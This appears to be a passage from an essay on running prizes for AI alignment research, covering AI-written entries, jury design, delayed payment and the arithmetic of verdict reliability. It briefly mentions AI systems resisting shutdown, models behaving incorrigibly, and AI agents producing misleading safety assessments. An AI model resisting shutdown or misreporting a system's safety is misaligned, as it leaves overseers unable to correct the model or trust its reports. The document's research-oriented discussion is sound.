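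In a sample of 40 publications, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old at publication. Age alone doesn't make a result wrong, though. The paper notes that a 500-day-old study may still be the best evidence of what a past intervention did, while a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if its conclusion is too broad.

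The bulk production of essays is the newest difficulty, and it affects argued work most. NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its position paper track, where authors argue for a view, to be substantially human-written. Of the 969 submissions, it rejected 178 without review and asked for evidence of human writing for another 123. An AI detector gave its maximum score to 28.2% of the position papers, but to only 2.1% of a sample from the datasets and evaluations track.

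These percentages depend heavily on the detector's settings. When the chairs had it examine passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350, the 28.2% figure fell to about 2%. The detector also measures wording, not the quality of an argument. But we would expect the contrast between the tracks, since a model can write an argument more easily than it can collect a useful dataset.

Student essay contests have the same problem. HeadTopics' *UBA Essay Competition Judges Confirm 35 Percent AI Use in 2026 Entries* (2026) reports that judges of a Nigerian competition suspected AI writing in 35% to 40% of more than 12,000 entries. Some of their evidence was weak, such as polished American English, but they also found identical introductions in several essays.

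### Matching the practice to the kind of work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes alignment research that people can evaluate by experiments or formal methods from conceptual research that they can't. The distinction also helps in judging a prize, but a single entry often contains both kinds of work. Thornley's winning entry on shutdown, for example, included theorems that anyone could check. Only experiments can show whether training produces the agents he described, and it is still a matter of argument whether such agents would stay safe as they became more capable.

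An organiser should therefore ask entrants to label each of their main claims as proved, tested or argued. Otherwise jurors may let a correct theorem lend its authority to a doubtful claim about what the theorem means for real systems. The practices suit these kinds of claim differently:

| Practice | Proved | Tested | Only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Fix the exact statement to prove | Name the measurement and the systems it covers | Essential, with room to reject the premise |
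| Mixed jury | Useful for judging importance | Useful for choosing fair tests | Essential |
| Concealed names | Makes little difference to checking | Helpful, though code may identify the team | Most valuable, but often fails |
| Published reasons | A short report is enough | Say which results persuaded the jury | Essential |
| Right to withhold | Keep the full prize for a complete proof | Use it if nobody can repeat the result | Use it sparingly, with smaller awards for partial work |
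| Delayed payment | Until someone has checked the proof | Until another team has repeated the test | A small part of the prize only |
| Correction | Publish the repair, or note that the claim failed | Note which systems the result still covers | Publish objections and let the award stand |

A question about alignment can be biased as easily as one about Leibniz. If an organiser asks how best to make a powerful AI system accept being switched off, people who think of AI as a controllable tool will reject the assumption that it would resist. They could answer if the organiser instead asked for the strongest reason to expect systems trained by current methods to resist, and for the best reply to that reason.

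A neutral question also has to be narrow. Harms invited proposals on almost any aspect of corrigibility, and describes the results in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*. Many applicants wanted to show that current models sometimes behave incorrigibly, which he thought was easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work or a mathematical definition of corrigibility, although he would have welcomed both. An organiser who wants conceptual work should ask for it explicitly.

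The mixed jury needs members from both of Field's groups, and the sceptics among them need paid time to read the main literature so that they can tell which ideas are new. The organiser should look at the spread of the jurors' scores as well as the average. An essay that one group admires and the other thinks worthless may be more valuable than one that everybody finds acceptable, but the acceptable one would get the higher average.

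Concealing names is more controversial, because Harms found that he often learned more from an applicant's identity than from the application. He admits that this favours well-known people and makes the field insular. His approach makes more sense for a grant than for a prize, because a grantmaker has to predict whether somebody will do good work, while a prize jury can judge the finished work directly.

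Identity still matters when somebody may have submitted an essay they don't understand. After the jurors have scored the entries, someone outside the jury who knows the names can call each finalist, ask them to explain their main argument and report only whether they could. Harms held video calls with the finalists he was least sure about.

These calls would also help if anybody questioned a winner later. The Free Press's *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026) reports that readers and judges for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize reduced 7,806 entries to five winners in successive rounds, and that people then alleged AI had written one of the winning stories. An organiser who had already talked to the winner about the work could respond to such an allegation better than one who had only read it.

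Publishing the jury's reasons suits every kind of work, but later entrants can use them to learn what the jurors like. Some of Harms's applicants seemed to cite his theory of corrigibility only to please him. He thinks the benefits of openness outweigh this drawback. Replacing some of a panel's jurors after each contest would make it harder for entrants to tailor their work to the jury's tastes.

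The right to withhold the prize is easiest to defend for proofs, because people can see whether a proof is complete. No argument is ever complete in that sense, so jurors with high standards could always withhold the prize. For arguments, the organiser should therefore announce a minimum standard, such as answering the best-known objections. If no entry meets it, the jury can withhold the main prize and still pay smaller amounts for a useful new objection or a clear account of why some approach fails.

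Waiting is a little more useful for arguments about AI than it was for those about metaphysics, because a claim about what more capable models will do may become testable within a year or two. Each entrant should therefore say what result would count against their argument and when it might be observable.

The speed of the field also makes corrections harder to interpret. Suppose a winning experiment correctly describes a model from 2026, but a model from 2028 behaves differently. The winner made a mistake only if they claimed the result would hold for later models. Otherwise, the organiser can add a note about the newer model and let the award stand.

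### What the judging costs

The example below shows how these practices fit together in one design. All its inputs are assumptions, though the figure of 120 entries is close to the 118 that AI Alignment Awards received.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Entries | 120 |
| First reading | Two readers per entry, 1.5 hours each |
| Final reading | Seven jurors read 12 finalists, 5 hours per finalist |
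| Value of an hour | $100 |
| Share of entries that are sound | 5% |
| Share that the jury passes | 80% of sound entries, 10% of unsound ones |
| Share that a later check passes | 80% of sound entries, 20% of unsound ones |
| Prize | $50,000, with 40% at the verdict and 60% after 18 months |
| Winners who pass the later check | Half |

The first reading takes 120 × 2 × 1.5 = 360 hours and the final takes 12 × 7 × 5 = 420 hours. The total is 780 hours, or $78,000, so the judging costs more than the prize. Each juror spends 60 hours on the final, which is a lot to ask of a busy researcher without pay.

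Every entry costs $300 to read the first time, even if its author produced it in five minutes. If people sent in another 120 worthless AI-written essays, the organiser would spend an extra $36,000 to find the same few good ones. The simplest protection is to limit how many essays each person can enter. The organiser could also have the first readers start with a one-page summary and stop there if it makes no sense, though this would penalise people who explain good ideas badly.

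AI models can do some of the reading. The 2026 AAAI conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes this as the first trial of its kind at a major conference. Participants liked how the AI reviews handled technical points but saw them as "complementary rather than interchangeable" with human reviews, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). A prize jury could likewise use a model to look for faulty steps and earlier work, without giving it a vote.

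### How far to trust a verdict

Here, an entry is sound if its main claim would survive every objection a competent critic could raise. This definition is clear enough for proofs but much vaguer for arguments, because the two groups of experts may never agree on which arguments qualify. The figures that follow therefore mean less for entries that rely on arguments.

On these assumptions, 6 of the 120 entries are sound and 114 are not. The jury passes 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the others:

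6 × 0.8 = 4.8 sound entries, and 114 × 0.1 = 11.4 unsound ones

A passed entry is therefore sound with probability 4.8 / 16.2, or about 30%. The final has room for only 12 of the 16 entries that pass, but if the readers can't tell them apart and choose at random, the probability stays the same.

This result is discouraging for a jury that judges 80% of the sound entries and 90% of the unsound ones correctly, and it arises because unsound entries far outnumber sound ones. Passing 90% of the sound entries instead of 80% would raise the probability that a passed entry is sound to only 32%, while passing 5% of the unsound entries instead of 10% would raise it to 46%. If the aim is to avoid a bad winner, extra effort is therefore better spent looking for faults in the finalists than searching the rejected entries again.

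Now suppose that independent checkers examine the passed entries later. They pass 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the others:

4.8 × 0.8 = 3.84 sound entries, and 11.4 × 0.2 = 2.28 unsound ones

An entry that passes both the jury and the check is sound with probability 3.84 / 6.12, or about 63%. The check is cheap if the organiser applies it only to the winner. It would cost $4,000 if we also assume that two outsiders each work 20 hours at $100 an hour.

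The result depends heavily on how many entries are sound to begin with:

| Sound entries at the start | Probability that a passed entry is sound | After the later check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 40% |
| 5% | 30% | 63% |
| 10% | 47% | 78% |

Nobody knows the true share of entries that are sound. Harms thought that about 10% of more than 100 grant applications were very promising and another 15% promising. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that he funded eight and thought many others deserved money. But a promising plan is much easier to produce than a sound answer, so 5% may well be too high. Many worthless essays would lower the share further. If 120 were added, the probability that a passed entry is sound would be 17%, or 45% after the check.

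### When the jury and the checkers make the same mistakes

The 63% figure assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent of the jury's. But the only unsound entries the checkers see are the ones the jury mistook for sound. If the jury missed an error because it was an assumption that everyone in the field makes, checkers from the same field will probably miss it too.

Suppose the checkers repeat the jury's favourable verdict in a share s of cases and judge independently in the rest. They then pass a sound entry with probability s + 0.8(1 − s) and an unsound one with probability s + 0.2(1 − s).

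| Cases in which the checkers repeat the jury's verdict | Passed entries that also pass the check | Probability that these are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 63% |
| A quarter | 53% | 47% |
| Half | 69% | 39% |
| All | 100% | 30% |

As the checkers copy the jury more, a larger share of entries passes and the contest looks more successful, but the organiser learns less from the check.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a similar danger in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. If AI agents did this research, they could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments of a system's safety without intending to deceive. A jury assessing conceptual work has the same weakness, and adding jurors with the same training would not remove it.

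An AI model is not automatically an independent checker either. Harms gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, 93 of his grant applications and a draft of his criteria. They disagreed about whether the applicant was promising in 21% of cases. Harms usually decided that Claude had been right, so the exercise was useful, and it took only about 13 hours. But Claude was applying his criteria and could sometimes see his emails to the applicants. It could find places where he had applied the criteria badly, but it was unlikely to discover that the criteria were wrong.

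Their overall agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. They gave the same rating in 73% of cases, but as Harms himself pointed out, he had rejected about 75% of the applicants, so a judge who rejected everyone would have agreed with him at least as often. A prize organiser should look at agreement on the entries that at least one judge liked, because nearly everyone can agree about the bad ones.

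Two human first readers may also share a model's mistakes if both use it to assess an essay without telling anyone. The organiser would then be paying two readers for little more than one opinion. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that an AI-detection company examined 75,800 reviews submitted to the ICLR conference and judged 21% of them to be fully AI-generated. The company sells AI detection, so it has an interest in finding a high percentage.

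The checkers should therefore be people who differ from the jury, perhaps machine learning researchers or philosophers from outside the alignment community. They should write down their own verdict before they see the jury's reasons. Paying them a bonus for any serious fault they find would also help, provided that someone else decides which faults are serious.

### Paying in two parts

The winner receives 40% of the $50,000, or $20,000, at the verdict. The other $30,000 depends on the check 18 months later. If half of winners pass, a winner can expect

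$20,000 + 0.5 × $30,000 = $35,000

The assumption that half of winners pass the check is more optimistic than the 38% rate for all entries the jury passed. If the checkers are independent, it implies that half of winners are sound, so the jury would have to be fairly good at choosing among the entries it passed. A winner who passed the check would have an 80% chance of being sound. But one winner in ten would be sound and still lose the $30,000, because the checkers fail a fifth of sound entries. Winners should therefore be able to reply to the checkers before the final decision.

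Before the contest, a typical entrant can expect much less. If all 120 entrants had the same chance of winning, each could expect about $292. A strong entrant with a one-in-ten chance could expect $3,500, compared with $5,000 if the organiser paid everything at the verdict.

Splitting the payment gives entrants a reason to be careful. With independent checkers, a winner can expect $44,000 if the entry is sound and $26,000 if it is unsound. If the checkers repeat the jury's verdict half the time, these figures become $47,000 and $38,000, and the advantage of being right falls from $18,000 to $9,000. Entrants who understand this will shift some of their attention from being right to pleasing people who think like the jury.

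At 5% interest, waiting 18 months for an expected $15,000 reduces its value by about $1,100, so for a winner with a salary, the risk of failing the check matters far more than the wait. But for someone without a salary who lives on $4,000 a month, $20,000 covers five months, while the full prize would have covered more than a year. They may reasonably take paid work instead of entering, and the contest would then attract mostly people who already have jobs in the field.

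Combining the prize with grants can reduce this problem. The Corrigibility Research Fund tries to do this by giving grants to get work started and prizes once the results look good. An organiser could also offer winners without a salary a separate grant to continue their research. They would keep this grant whatever the checkers decided.

Holding back 60% of the prize suits experimental work, because another team can usually repeat an experiment within 18 months. That is too much for work that can only be judged by argument, because a failed check may just mean that the checkers hold a rival view. A quarter is enough for such work, and a winner could then expect $43,750 on average if half of winners passed. The organiser can pay for a proof as soon as competent people or a computer have checked it.

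The organiser must also explain the condition when advertising a $50,000 prize, because the advertisement would be misleading if half of the winners received only $20,000. The organiser saves $30,000 whenever a winner fails the check, so someone who does not benefit from the saving should appoint the checkers. Any money left over could go into the next contest.

### Signs that the design is failing

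Some problems will show during the first contest and others only after several. These would be reasons to change the rules:

- **Entries multiply, but the number that any juror would defend stays the same.** The readers are probably spending their time on bulk submissions, and good entries may get less attention as a result.
- **Finalists can't explain their own arguments.** This can end a contest whose purpose is to develop skill. IBTimes UK's *Game Development Competition For Students Spectacularly Shuts Down Over AI Slop* (2026) reports that an Australian competition is closing after 12 years because its organisers found it increasingly hard to tell what students had made themselves. An alignment prize can survive some AI assistance, since a good argument is useful whoever wrote it, but not if nobody can answer questions about the winning entry.
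- **Entries that jurors recognised score much higher than the rest,** and outside readers who don't know the authors see no such difference.
- **Winning essays keep repeating the jurors' published theories.** Entrants may have learned to write for the jury.
- **The winner depends on one juror.** If removing almost any single score changes the result, the jury should divide the prize or say publicly how close the decision was.
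- **Nearly every winner passes the later check.** The winners may be excellent, but the checkers may also be repeating the jury's mistakes. The organiser can test this by secretly including a rejected essay with a known fault among the entries they examine.
- **Critics find a fatal objection within weeks of the award, and the jury's reasons don't mention it.** The jury probably lacked somebody who understood the other side.
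- **People without salaries stop entering after the first delayed payment.** The organiser should ask them why before blaming the delay.
- **Jurors refuse to serve again.** Sixty hours may be too much, and a jury of people with time to spare may be worse than a smaller one that includes busy experts.

The organiser should decide before the first contest which of these signs would make them change the design and which would make them stop. After the verdict, they will have a reason to explain each sign away because they will have a winner to defend.
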